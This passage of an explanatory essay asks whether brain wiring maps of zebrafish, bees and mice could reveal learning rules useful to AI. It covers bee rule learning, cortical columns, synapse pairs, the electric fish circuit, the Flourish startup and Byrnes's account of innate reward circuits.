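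Good predictions alone wouldn't reveal how the fish learns. Researchers would have to trace how a swimming stroke that moves the fish too far, or not far enough, changes the strength of the next one. *Connectivity and dynamics across an entire vertebrate brain* (Chen, 2026) announces results on learning in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that adjusts movements, for a reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves. Researchers have long studied this reflex, so there is a risk that the map will again mainly confirm what they expected.

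If a learning method built from the fish's circuit beats AI's existing methods, then AI can learn from animals other than mammals, and a mouse map becomes much less urgent. That would be good evidence for C, since a way of learning that flies share with mammals probably evolved before fish did. If the team fully explains how the fish learns and finds nothing new to AI, C becomes less likely, while A and D remain possible.

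However, finding nothing would be weak evidence against C, because a larva learns little. It gets used to repeated disturbances, avoids places where it has had shocks, and can learn to move its tail when a light comes on. An adult zebrafish has about 100 times as many neurons. The larva does have a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals includes the cortex. In *Recurrent Networks across Inter- and Intra-Regions in the Whole Brain Vertebrate Connectome*, a Harvard team reports long loops joining the pallium to a region deeper in the brain. These may correspond to the loops between the cortex and the thalamus in mammals. If so, a fish could help explain part of what interests people about the mouse.

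The recordings are also too slow. They track calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, at about one image a second, roughly a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons. They would miss a learning rule that depends on the exact timing of spikes. The data come from only one fish, and its map shows the wiring only at the end of the session, so it can't show which synapses changed. *Fish1.5*, a second dataset with wiring and activity from the same larva, covers only part of the brain.

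Researchers have already used wiring to predict activity in one small part of the zebrafish brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 model of about 3,000 brainstem neurons that took its connections from one fish and correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 others. Whole-brain results will take longer. Researchers who want early access to the Janelia data must agree not to submit papers on it before 1 December 2027.

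### Bees and abstract rules

A worker honeybee has about 810,000 neurons, nearly six times as many as a fly, in a brain of about one cubic millimetre, according to *Arthropod spatial cognition*. Bees can learn rules that people once thought required a much larger brain.

*Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) reviews the evidence, much of it from a 2001 experiment. Bees flew into a Y-shaped maze with a coloured disc at the entrance and another in each arm. The arm whose disc matched the entrance held sugar water. After 60 trials with blue and yellow, the bees saw black-and-white stripes for the first time and tended to choose the arm whose stripes matched the entrance. Bees trained on stripes or smells could transfer the rule to colours. Other bees learned to pick the arm that didn't match.

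*Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* notes that nobody had shown this transfer between senses even in non-human primates. Bees can also match by number. In *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, they matched three blue dots to three yellow lemons, but Giurfa reports that they became unreliable at four items.

Critics suggest that the bees were only following their habit of sticking to one kind of flower. Giurfa replies that this habit depends on finding food at the flower, and the bees got none at the entrance. The habit also can't explain how some bees learned to choose the pattern that was different. A harder problem is that these were experienced foragers, and nobody knows what they had learned before they entered the maze. Their choices were random at first, which suggests that they didn't already know the rule, but past experience may still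 have helped them learn it, so 60 trials may understate how much data a bee needs.

The rule may also be less abstract than it looks. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network inspired by the insect brain* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) describes a model of the bee's mushroom body that learns the rule without ever comparing two patterns. The model relies on Kenyon cells responding up to 50% less to something the bee has just encountered, an effect that lasts several minutes.

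Suppose a new pattern produces a total response of 100 and a repeated one produces 60. A few inhibitory neurons fire only when the total goes above 80, so only new patterns activate them, and they hold back the neurons that make the bee approach. Each time a bee training to match flies to the new pattern, it finds no sugar and the inhibitory connections get stronger. Eventually it avoids whatever is new and picks the pattern it saw at the entrance. If a bee is training to choose the different pattern, the new pattern leads to sugar, the connections weaken, and the bee comes to prefer novelty. The rule transfers to any colour or smell because the inhibitory neurons respond to newness and not to the pattern itself.

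The model learned at about the same rate as real bees, which were right about 75% of the time, and it handled new patterns as well as they did. Nobody has shown that bees use this mechanism. But flies' Kenyon cells also respond less to repeated smells, and flies have output neurons that detect novelty, so a fly may have most of the parts the mechanism needs.

Other evidence from bees is harder to explain by novelty. Martin-Ordas (2025), in *Relational similarity in wild bumblebees*, put wild bumblebees in a tube with three paper strips, one dipped in sugar water, then replaced them with three new strips dipped in plain water. Without training, the bees chose the strip in the matching position more often than chance. They did worse when the sugar had been on the middle strip, as apes do in a similar test. When Martin-Ordas shifted the new strips sideways, the bees did best when the correct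 strip was also the nearest, so they were probably relying partly on distance.

*Cognitive primitives of the insect brain* (Waddell and Park, 2025) makes a broader case for something like C. It lists four basic abilities that insects share with people: taking longer over harder decisions, exploring to gather information, learning without an immediate reward, and generalising. For example, flies take longer to tell two strengths of a smell apart when the strengths are closer together. Waddell and Park suggest that human thinking may come from expanding such abilities, not from entirely new mechanisms. If they are right, a fly or a bee could contain the insight. But their view also fits D, because AI already does expansion well, and it may already have the basic mechanisms or be able to do without them.

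The cheapest test is to try teaching flies the matching rule, which requires no map. Giurfa wrote that honeybees were the only insects known to learn "same" and "different". If flies can learn the rule, a bee's larger brain isn't necessary for this kind of abstraction, and a bee map would probably add little to the fly's. If they can't, the next step would be to map a bee's mushroom body and compare it with the fly's, to see whether the inhibitory neurons connect to the output neurons as Cope and colleagues propose. Silencing those neurons in live bees would show whether bees need them to learn the rule. If bees turned out to have some other mechanism that flies lack, and it proved useful to AI, RussellThor would be right that the fly was too small but wrong that the answer needed a mammal.

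A bee's whole brain has about the same volume as the cube of mouse cortex that researchers have already imaged, but several times as many neurons. Biologists have so far mapped only parts of any bee's brain. Sayre traced more than 1,300 neurons in the bumblebee's navigation centre (*A projectome of the bumblebee central complex*), and Gillet, Sayre and colleagues examined the same region in six insect species (*A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects*, 2026). They saved effort by imaging most of the region coarsely and only small parts finely enough to see synapses. Researchers could use the same approach on the bee's mushroom body without waiting for a complete map of the brain.

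## Whether a map of mouse cortex would show how it learns

If mammals learn in a way that insects and fish can't, they most likely do it in the cortex, the sheet of tissue that covers most of a mammal's brain. The mouse's cortex is small, and neuroscientists have better tools for studying it than for almost any other. It is about a millimetre thick and has six layers of cells. Signals from the senses arrive mostly in layer 4, through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Cells in layers 2 and 3 pass them on to other parts of the cortex, and many cells in layers 5 and 6 send output to regions beneath the cortex. Human cortex is about three times as thick and far larger in area, but it has the same six layers.

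The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle reported in 1957 that vertically stacked cells in a cat's cortex tended to respond to the same kind of touch. In 1978 he proposed that every part of the cortex performs the same basic operation, and that areas differ mainly in what they connect to. If so, a larger brain may mostly have more copies of the same basic unit. At roughly 10,000 neurons per column, a mouse's cortex has about 1,000 columns and a human's about 1.6 million. This is why RussellThor hopes that one well-understood column would scale, much as AI developers enlarge a transformer by adding more identical blocks.

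Adam Marblestone draws nearly the same comparison in Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Marblestone runs Convergent Research, the organisation behind the mapping group E11 Bio, and used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team. He thinks that a mouse's cortex is much like a human's, and that a smaller cortex differs from a larger one by only a few genes, just as a six-layer transformer differs from an eight-layer one by a few lines of code.

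### How uniform the cortex is

The best evidence that different areas of cortex learn in the same way comes from ferrets. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that nerves from the eyes grew into the part of the thalamus that normally handles sound, which then sent visual signals to the auditory cortex. Many cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do, and tests published in 2000 showed that the ferrets could see lights using their auditory cortex. This sight was less sharp than normal, and the cells were less neatly arranged than in visual cortex. Still, the result is hard to explain if each area has its own way of learning.

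In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues at the Allen Institute sorted neurons from two distant areas of mouse cortex by the genes they used, and found 133 types. Nearly all the inhibitory types occurred in both areas, but most of the excitatory types, which carry signals from one area to another, occurred in only one.

The idea that cell counts are uniform across the cortex has held up less well. In 1980 Andrew Rockel, Robert Hiorns and Thomas Powell counted neurons in narrow strips running through the cortex of mice, rats, cats, monkeys and people. They found about 110 per strip nearly everywhere, and the one big exception was the primary visual cortex of primates. Later researchers counted neurons by dissolving the tissue and found that the number under a square millimetre of surface varies about threefold among primates alone.

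The column may not be a functional unit. In 2005 Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed 50 years of work and concluded that nobody had found a function for it. Some squirrel monkeys have clear columns for the left and right eye in their visual cortex and others have hardly any, with no known effect on how well they see. Hubel and Wiesel found that cats have columns of cells that prefer lines at the same angle. In mice, cells with different preferences are mixed together, so a mouse map wouldn't contain such columns.

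A bigger cortex also differs from a smaller one in more than size. Sahil Loomba and colleagues compared small maps of mouse, macaque and human cortex in 2022 and found that the network of connections between inhibitory cells was much larger in the primates than in the mouse.

These differences matter less if researchers are looking for a learning rule. Image networks and language models have different layouts, but people train both with backpropagation. Similarly, one rule could work across the cortex even if no two areas have quite the same cells. The ferret experiments are evidence for this weaker claim, which is the one RussellThor's argument depends on. Studying a single column still might not be enough, because many of its synapses, possibly most, come from neurons outside it, and an error signal from another area would arrive through those synapses.

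### A finished weight and the rule that made it

Steven Byrnes believes that the cortex runs one large learning algorithm, but he doubts that a map would reveal it. In his view, measuring cortical connections mostly means measuring the parameters of a trained model, which gives only indirect information about the algorithm that trained it. Neuroscientists already have a vast literature on how the cortex is laid out, so he expects further maps to add little. He is much more hopeful about maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem, where most of the wiring is innate.

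A single synapse is enough to show the problem. It has strength *w* and always receives an input of 1, so its output is *w*. The correct output is 2, and the error is (w − 2)². Two learning rules start from *w* = 0.

Gradient descent works out the slope of the error, 2(w − 2), and moves *w* a fixed fraction of the way down it. If the fraction is a quarter, the change is

Δw = −¼ · 2(w − 2) = ½(2 − w)

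so each step covers half the remaining distance. The other rule is trial and error. It raises or lowers *w* by 0.5 at random, keeps the change if the error fell, and undoes it otherwise.

| Step | Gradient descent | Trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 (tried −0.5, undone) |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 1.0 (tried 0.5, undone) |
| 5 | 1.94 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.97 | 2.0 |
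| 20 | 2.00 | 2.0 |

By step 20 both synapses have a strength of 2, so a map made then would show them as identical. Someone who had watched the first six steps could tell the rules apart, because one changes the strength by smaller and smaller amounts and the other by equal amounts with pauses.

The weights in a real network may contain some evidence of the rule that set them, because many sets of weights can do a job equally well and different rules may tend to settle on different ones. The size of the brain is also a clue. Trial and error slows down roughly in proportion to the number of weights that change at once, because it gets harder to tell which change helped. The simplest version would therefore be far too slow for a cortex with billions of synapses, but theorists could work this out without a map.

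Patel raised a similar objection with Marblestone, that AI researchers can read every weight in a language model but still can't explain from the weights why it is intelligent. Marblestone answered that people do understand language models in one useful sense, since they know the architecture, the learning rule, the starting weights and the training data. Patel pointed out that they know these things because they built the models. Marblestone wants to describe the brain in the same terms, and doesn't think anyone needs to trace how the cortex represents the Golden Gate Bridge.

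### Inherited, learned or accidental

An adult's cortex also differs from a trained network in that some of its wiring was there before training began. Nobody knows how much, but Zador's genomic bottleneck sets a limit. The mouse genome has about 2.7 billion letters at two bits each, so it can hold at most 5.4 billion bits, or 0.7 gigabytes. (Patel gives three gigabytes for the human genome, but three billion letters at two bits each come to 0.75.)

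If the whole brain were as dense in synapses as the mapped cube of cortex, it would have about 220 billion of them. Naming the two neurons that each one joins takes 52 bits, so a full list would need

220 billion × 52 ≈ 11 trillion bits

which is about 2,000 times what the genome could hold if it did nothing else. The synapse count could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but that wouldn't close the gap.

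The genome could easily hold rules for how types of cell connect. With 100 types, a table giving the chance that each type connects to each other type would have 10,000 entries and, at ten bits an entry, take 100,000 bits. As a rough guide to reading a map, patterns that depend only on cell type could be innate, while experience, activity that arises within the brain, or chance must mostly determine which particular cells of those types connect.

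Researchers can learn more by comparing maps from animals of different ages than from a single map. Anjali Gour and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research mapped small blocks of cortex from mice between five and 28 days old. At five days, inhibitory cells that connect to the long upper dendrites of their neighbours already chose their targets almost as accurately as in adults. Those that connect to cell bodies became accurate only between days five and nine, probably by making too many synapses and then removing the wrong ones. Researchers could not have seen this difference in an adult map, where both kinds of cell have the right targets.

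Researchers therefore can't tell from an adult map alone what the mouse was born with and what it learned. A map of a newborn, or maps of several genetically identical adults with different experiences, would help, but either would require another mapping project.

### A map as a filter for candidate rules

Marblestone's reply to the trained-weights objection is that theorists already have a short list of candidate learning rules, so nobody has to read the rule off the map. He suggests thinking of the connectome as "a huge number of additional constraints" that would help to choose among them. The open questions include whether the cortex learns by something like backpropagation and whether a synapse changes in response to local signals or a global one. He also points out how little anyone knows about the basics, such as whether the prefrontal cortex connects to the auditory cortex in the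 same way as to the visual cortex. Neuroscientists can answer such questions one experiment at a time, but a map would let them answer thousands at once.

The best-known candidates do make different demands on the wiring.

| Candidate | How a synapse finds out about the error | Wiring it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backpropagation | The error travels back along connections that mirror the forward ones | Two-way connections with matching strengths |
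| Feedback alignment | The error travels back along fixed, random connections | Two-way connections, which needn't match at first |
| Predictive coding | Some cells hold a prediction and others signal how far it was off | Separate prediction and error cells, joined in a regular pattern |
| Global reward signal | One broadcast signal reports how well things went | Widespread fibres for a messenger such as dopamine |

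Some of these differences fade as the animal learns. In feedback alignment, the forward connections gradually come to resemble the random backward ones, so a trained network looks a little like one that uses exact backpropagation. The cortex could also have precise backward connections for some other purpose, such as attention.

The strength of Marblestone's reply depends on how sharply each constraint separates the candidates. If eight rules are equally likely at first, the right one starts at 12.5%. If a map supplies five independent features, each twice as likely under the right rule as under the others, the right rule's probability rises to 32/(32 + 7), or 82%. If each feature is only 1.1 times as likely, five raise it to 19% and fifty raise it to 94%. A very large number of constraints could therefore make up for their weakness, but only if they were independent, and features of one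 animal's cortex are seldom independent.

The right learning rule also has to be among the candidates being tested. In the interview, Marblestone mentions György Buzsáki, a neuroscientist who thinks the concepts borrowed from AI and psychology are made up, and that the field should start from the brain and find new ones. If Buzsáki is right, a map could rule out every candidate without revealing a replacement. Marblestone would fund both kinds of research, but guesses that the approach using AI's vocabulary will more or less work.

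Aran Nayebi, Sanjana Srivastava, Surya Ganguli and Daniel Yamins tested in 2020 which measurements would identify a learning rule. They trained artificial networks of many designs with four rules and recorded summary statistics as the networks learned. Then they trained a program to guess the rule from the statistics. It could separate the rules using the weights alone, which supports Marblestone. But statistics about the units' activity were more robust to noise and missing data than statistics about the weights. The researchers concluded that the most promising experiment would record several hundred neurons repeatedly, at widely spaced times over the course of learning.

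A connectome shows every weight, but only at a single moment. Nayebi and colleagues used summary statistics and didn't need to follow particular synapses, so small maps from animals at different stages of learning might be enough. Five cubes the size of the existing one would cover only about 1% of a mouse's brain, but they might be more useful for studying how it learns than one complete map.

### What the cubic millimetre has shown so far

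Francis Crick wrote in 1979 that it was no use asking for the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain along with the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) came close to supplying both in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. They recorded about 75,000 excitatory neurons in one mouse, in 14 sessions over a week, and then mapped the wiring of the same tissue. The mouse watched videos and had no task to learn, so the data can show what a mature visual cortex is like but not how it changes with practice.

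The main result about wiring is that neurons with similar responses tend to connect. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, reliably traced the outgoing fibres of 148 neurons and found 4,811 recorded neurons that received synapses from them. To measure similarity, they trained a neural network to predict the recorded neurons' responses, ran it on 250 new ten-second clips, and compared the predictions for each pair of neurons.

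Neurons with similar responses might connect more often just because their branches run close together. To test this, Ding and colleagues compared each neuron's synaptic partners with bystanders, cells whose dendrites came within five micrometres of its axon without forming a synapse. The partners' responses were more similar to the neuron's own. This held within and between layers and areas, including for feedback connections from higher visual areas to the primary one. Pairs with more similar responses also had larger synapses. The similarity that mattered was in the features the cells responded to, not in the part of the scene they covered.

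*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* tests the rule with a different measure of similarity, based on the images that excite each cell most. Across 706 connected pairs, connected cells were again more alike than unconnected ones. This is further evidence that the finding does not depend on how similarity is measured, but because the data came from the same mouse, it does not show that the finding holds in other animals.

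Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection strengthens when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another. Similar cells fire together, so his rule would lead us to expect this like-to-like wiring. But Ding and colleagues also trained artificial networks with loops on a simple classification task, and these developed the same preference to about the same degree. AI researchers normally train such networks by backpropagation. If both rules produce like-to-like wiring, finding it in a mouse doesn't help us tell which rule is at work. The pattern probably does something useful, though, because cutting the like-to-like connections harmed the artificial networks more than cutting random ones.

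Much of the wiring may not come from seeing. In a 2014 study, Ho Ko, Thomas Mrsic-Flogel and Sonja Hofer raised mice in complete darkness and found that neurons with similar responses still connected preferentially with each other. For responses to natural films, this preference was weaker than in mice raised in the light, so experience has some effect. But a good part of the pattern must come from growth or from activity the brain produces by itself.

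### Synapses with a shared history

Pairs of synapses offer a more promising clue. Sometimes an axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both then have the same sending and receiving cells, so a learning rule that depends only on how those cells fire should change both by the same amount. Each pair is therefore a natural experiment for testing such rules, and a map is the only practical way to find large numbers of these pairs.

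In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues studied a small block of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory, and found that when two synapses joined the same axon to the same dendrite, they were almost identical in size. The team calculated from the small differences that a synapse can have at least 26 distinguishable strengths, or about 4.7 bits of information. AI developers independently arrived at a similar precision, and often run language models with weights rounded to between four and eight bits.

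In 2022, Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues used a map of a small piece of mouse visual cortex to study synapses between excitatory cells in layers 2 and 3. They found that synapse sizes fitted a sum of two parts, one that was either small or large and one that varied continuously. Two synapses joining the same pair of cells usually matched in the first part, but their continuous parts were uncorrelated. The simplest reading is that a learning rule switches synapses between two states, and that the rest of the variation is mostly random drift. This would be a difference from most artificial networks, whose weights can take any value, though it could also be a limitation that the brain has to work around.

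In mouse cortex, a synapse's size is a fair guide to its strength. In 2021 a group in Zurich measured the electrical strength of individual synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope and found that strength rose in proportion to size. A mouse map can therefore give information about synaptic strength that fly maps probably don't, if learning in the fly's mushroom body leaves the number of synapses unchanged.

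This supports Marblestone to some extent, because the pairs constrain the learning rule. A rule that gave every synapse its own precise error signal, regardless of which cells it joins, would have trouble explaining why paired synapses are similar. But backpropagation in its usual form is also consistent with this similarity, because it calculates each weight's change from the activity of the sending unit and the error of the receiving unit, and paired synapses share both.

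In April 2025, William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama of the University of California, San Diego, showed in *Science* that one neuron can use several learning rules. They watched single synapses in the motor cortex of living mice as the animals learned a movement. The neurons they studied have upper dendrites that reach towards the surface of the brain and lower dendrites around the cell body. Synapses on the lower dendrites got stronger when they were active as the cell fired. Synapses on the upper dendrites got stronger when they were active together with their neighbours on the same branch, whether or not the cell fired. When the researchers stopped the cells from firing, the lower synapses strengthened less and the upper ones strengthened as before.

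Having different rules for upper and lower synapses goes against the idea of a single learning rule in the cortex, unless that rule has several parts. The two rules may help with credit assignment, since theorists have long suspected that signals from higher areas, which arrive mostly on the upper dendrites, could guide how a cell changes. No map would have revealed the two rules, because both kinds of synapse look much the same. But a map becomes more useful once the rules are known, because it shows where on the dendrite every synapse sits. Researchers could check whether neighbouring upper synapses are more alike in size than neighbouring lower ones, and whether a pair of synapses is less alike when one is on an upper branch and the other on a lower one.

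### The circuit where a map did explain learning

The map of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain comes closest to what people hope to get from a map of mouse cortex. The circuit pairs fast and slow cells, and it also has a middle layer, so learning in it requires solving the credit assignment problem.

Some of an elephantfish's cells receive a warning before each of its own electric pulses, which helps cancel the interference from the pulse. Infobae's *Cómo el pez elefante silencia su propio ruido para encontrar alimento* (2026) describes the learning rule. A connection weakens when its signal reaches a cell that is already active, and slowly recovers at other times. If the fish's own pulse adds 10 to a cell's input, the connections carrying the warning weaken until they deliver 10 less, and the pulse cancels out. The warning does not predict an insect larva in the mud that adds 1, so the larva's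 signal gets through. Weakening is about eight times faster than recovery in the cells that send the circuit's output and about 60 times faster in the middle-layer cells that feed them.

A middle-layer cell has to learn something that helps the output cells, although it has no direct access to their errors. Seven years before the map came out, *Continual Learning in a Multi-Layer Network of an Electric Fish* (Muller, Zadina and colleagues, 2019) explained how the fish manages this. Each middle-layer cell keeps the signals that drive its learning largely separate from the signals it passes on, so it can learn and send signals at the same time. The wiring in effect solves the credit assignment problem in advance by connecting cells according to how they learn, so that what a middle-layer cell learns suits the output cell it feeds.

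The map shows that the wiring follows this plan closely. Both layers have two opposite kinds of cell, one that becomes more active when the electric field rises and one that becomes less active. Middle-layer cells connect to output cells of the opposite kind at all but one of 3,527 synapses. Nobody could have seen this from the positions of the cells, which looked like a tangle, according to Nathaniel Sawtell, one of the study's leaders.

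The team cut part of one fish's hindbrain into 3,534 sections, traced the cells with software, and had people identify 29,694 synapses among 5,016 cells. They combined the result with recordings to build a computer model. The model kept cancelling its own pulses during ten simulated minutes of interference from other fish, which emit pulses at unpredictable times. Living fish also kept cancelling their own pulses during such interference.

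The fish circuit shows that wiring can carry information about credit assignment, which is the best reason to think a mouse map might too. But the team already knew what the fish circuit was for, and its cells fall into clear types with known rules. In the cortex, nobody yet knows what a given column computes, and most connections join excitatory cells that look alike. A map will probably show how the cortex assigns credit if it does so with wiring between cell types, but the fish circuit is weak evidence that a map would show this if the cortex uses signals that depend on what each cell has learned.

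Even in the fish, nobody yet knows whether learning changes how a synapse looks. The team also hasn't recorded from one of the cell classes in a living fish, or measured how strongly the middle-layer cells inhibit one another. Leonard Maler, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, still sees it as a blueprint for work on more complicated brains. He told Huang (2026), in *Scientists study how the brain of a fish filters out signals*, that anyone who starts with the human brain is "immediately lost".

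### Simulating a column without a map

Some researchers have tried to understand a cortical column by simulating one. Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, and in 2015 his team published a detailed simulation of a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team had no connectome and had measured only a sample of cells, so a program filled the space with copies of these cells, found the places where axons and dendrites came close, and then removed contacts until the totals matched the team's measurements.

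The simulated tissue reproduced several kinds of activity that researchers had seen in animals, without the team adjusting it separately for each one. But it did not learn, and it gave AI no new method. Stacking columns only helps if the column does something useful, and a simulation can reproduce electrical activity accurately without showing whether the column is useful. The project ended in 2024.

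Its later work is more relevant because it modelled learning. András Ecker and colleagues used an enlarged version of the model, with more than 200,000 neurons, and added a calcium-based learning rule that other researchers had fitted to experiments on tissue slices. When they repeatedly showed the model the same patterns, only a small share of synapses changed much, and the model's responses became more reliable. The changes depended on which groups of cells fired together and on whether synapses sat close together on a dendrite. The team checked some of these predictions against the mouse cube, and they held.

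This is more or less the procedure Marblestone describes, in which researchers put a candidate rule into a model and test it against a map. It worked with a cubic millimetre, which weakens the case for waiting until someone maps a whole mouse brain. The rule it tested describes how single synapses change. Nobody has shown that a cortex using this rule could learn a difficult task, which is the part AI researchers would want.

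### Flourish's bet on the column

The largest private investment in research on the cortical column is in Flourish, which raised $500 million in June 2026. Thomas Reardon and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, founded the company in 2025. Reardon is a neuroscientist whose previous company developed the technology in Meta's gesture-sensing wristband. In April, Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Lux Capital, where Reardon is a venture partner, and Google Ventures had agreed to be major investors.

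The company wants to find the algorithm that cortical columns use and build AI on it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it hopes to cut the power that AI models use by more than a factor of ten, and plans an in-house neuroscience laboratory with its own electron microscopes. The energy goal makes its bet somewhat different from RussellThor's, because a column could suggest a more energy-efficient architecture even if the map gave no clue to how the column learns.

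It isn't clear that the brain's energy efficiency comes from its algorithm, though. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but in the Patel interview Marblestone and Patel attribute much of this efficiency to the hardware. Neurons are slow, low-voltage switches that store information where they compute, while ordinary AI chips use much of their energy moving data between memory and processor. If most of the brain's efficiency comes from its hardware, Flourish would need new chips as well as a new algorithm to match it.

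The work could take years, judging by the mouse cube. Bae and colleagues' crew cut the tissue in shifts around the clock for 12 days, and five microscopes then imaged it for about six months. Tracing and correcting took years more, and the main papers came out nine years after the US government programme behind them began. Software has improved since then, and Flourish could learn from smaller pieces, but turning a finished map into an algorithm would still be a separate job that nobody has done for the cortex.

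The result that news reports linked to Flourish's launch is the chess network, which was built on a fly larva's wiring and doesn't involve a cortical column. Joshua Vogelstein, a co-author of that work and now a co-founder of Flourish, commented on the larva's connectome when it came out. He told Axios' *Maggot brain map provides clues about learning* (2023) that a connectome was "unlikely to be sufficient" for understanding learning and intelligence, because it leaves out so much about how information flows. But he said that understanding the mechanism would probably require one.

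## Whether a map of mammalian reward circuits would help AI

Whatever rule the cortex uses to learn, something else has to determine what it learns to do. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, a reward function does this. A chess program's reward function can be as simple as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Animals can't learn from the outcomes that matter most to evolution, because an animal that dies can't use the lesson. Instead, they learn from many smaller rewards and punishments, such as food, warmth, pain, play and company.

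Marblestone thinks the reward circuits are the part of a mammal's brain that AI researchers have most to learn from. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he argues that these researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have hardly explored which training signals to use. Byrnes, who expects little from maps of the cortex, agrees that maps of the regions that produce these signals could be very useful.

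### The learning and steering subsystems

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the brain. Its connection strengths start out more or less random and its output useless, but it improves with experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, and the brainstem. Byrnes compares this subsystem to "business logic", such as the code in tax software that lists which forms to attach in which state. Its rules might include getting goosebumps when cold and, when underfed, feeling hungry, finding food more rewarding and becoming less fertile.

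The steering subsystem also sends rewards to the learning subsystem. Squirrels and people have roughly similar learning algorithms in their cortex, but a squirrel finds it rewarding to bury nuts and a person finds it rewarding to gain status.

Each subsystem needs its own sensory processing. A mouse runs when a dark shape expands overhead, because the shape is often a bird diving at it. Evolution couldn't have attached this reaction to the visual cortex, which learns its own patterns, because the neurons that will come to represent birds aren't fixed in advance. The mouse instead uses the superior colliculus, a separate and mostly innate visual area in the brainstem.

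### From a flinch to a word

But people also react to things that no innate detector could recognise, such as the word "spider". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said he knows of no good theory of how evolution encodes such high-level desires and fears. Marblestone told Patel that Byrnes has an answer.

Suppose a child knows spiders only from picture books and isn't afraid of them. One day something small and dark scuttles across the basement floor. A detector in her brainstem responds to that kind of movement, and she flinches. The detector would also respond to a centipede, and it would miss a venomous spider that sat still. The flinch feels bad, and that feeling acts as a punishment.

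It also trains another circuit, which Byrnes calls a short-term predictor. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he suggests that these predictors are mostly in the amygdala and nearby regions. A predictor receives signals from the cortex, where the child already has neurons for spiders, basements and gardens, and it learns to predict the flinch. A simple version of the learning rule is

Δw = ½ · (flinch − prediction)

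where *w* is the strength of the connection from one concept, the flinch is 1 or 0, and the prediction is the sum of the strengths for all the concepts active at that moment. Only active concepts change. The numbers here are invented.

| What happens | Prediction | Flinch | Spider | Basement | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any encounter | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A spider crosses the basement floor | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
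| She visits the basement and sees no spider | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A spider runs along the garden wall | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Someone in the kitchen says "spider" | 0.75 | | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose the predictor can trigger the reaction by itself once its prediction passes 0.6. The word activates the child's concept of a spider, the prediction reaches 0.75, and she shudders although there is no spider in the room. The basement alone gives a prediction of only 0.25, so it doesn't make her shudder.

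Byrnes adds a mechanism that stops the predictor from learning the wrong thing. If the child had been daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appeared, the predictor might have linked the singer to the flinch. He proposes that the brainstem also pulls her attention to what she is seeing, and that the predictor learns only while she is paying attention to it. This would also explain why hearing the word in the kitchen, with no spider in sight, doesn't weaken the fear.

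The genome therefore only needs to encode a crude detector, a reaction and a predictor, not a description of a spider. Byrnes thinks social instincts work in a similar way, starting from innate detectors for faces and voices.

Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and predictors and less confident about the role of attention, and he calls his detailed accounts of social instincts speculative. Marblestone describes the theory as "far from validated in its details". Experiments support the idea that particular cells outside the cortex produce particular drives. For example, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard found neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and so drive the animal to seek company. But such experiments don't test whether the brain has Byrnes's predictors.

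### Why a map should show this wiring

The objection that a map shows only trained weights applies much less to the innate detectors and reactions than to the predictors, whose connections depend on what one animal learned. Marblestone told Patel that neurons that have to connect without learning must somehow recognise each other, most likely by the proteins they carry. An innate circuit for flinching at insects would then need different cell types from a circuit for tasting salt. The wiring of each circuit should be much the same in every mouse, and the cell types would identify its parts.

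The mouse genome has room for rules about which cell types connect to which, even with 5,000 types. One bit for each possible connection from one type to another would take up only about 0.5% of the genome.

The figure of 5,000 comes from atlases of the mouse brain published in December 2023, which sort cells by the genes they use. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) reports 4,998 types, 97% of them neurons, among about 4.4 million cell nuclei. The midbrain had the greatest diversity, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which are parts of the brainstem. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) reports 5,322 types among about four million cells.

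Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, located nearly all of Yao's types in brain slices containing about ten million cells. The hindbrain, midbrain and hypothalamus had far more types of neuron than other regions, and a neuron's 50 nearest neighbours there included a wider mix of types. Because Zhang's team worked from Yao's list, the atlas confirms where the types are but isn't an independent count of them.

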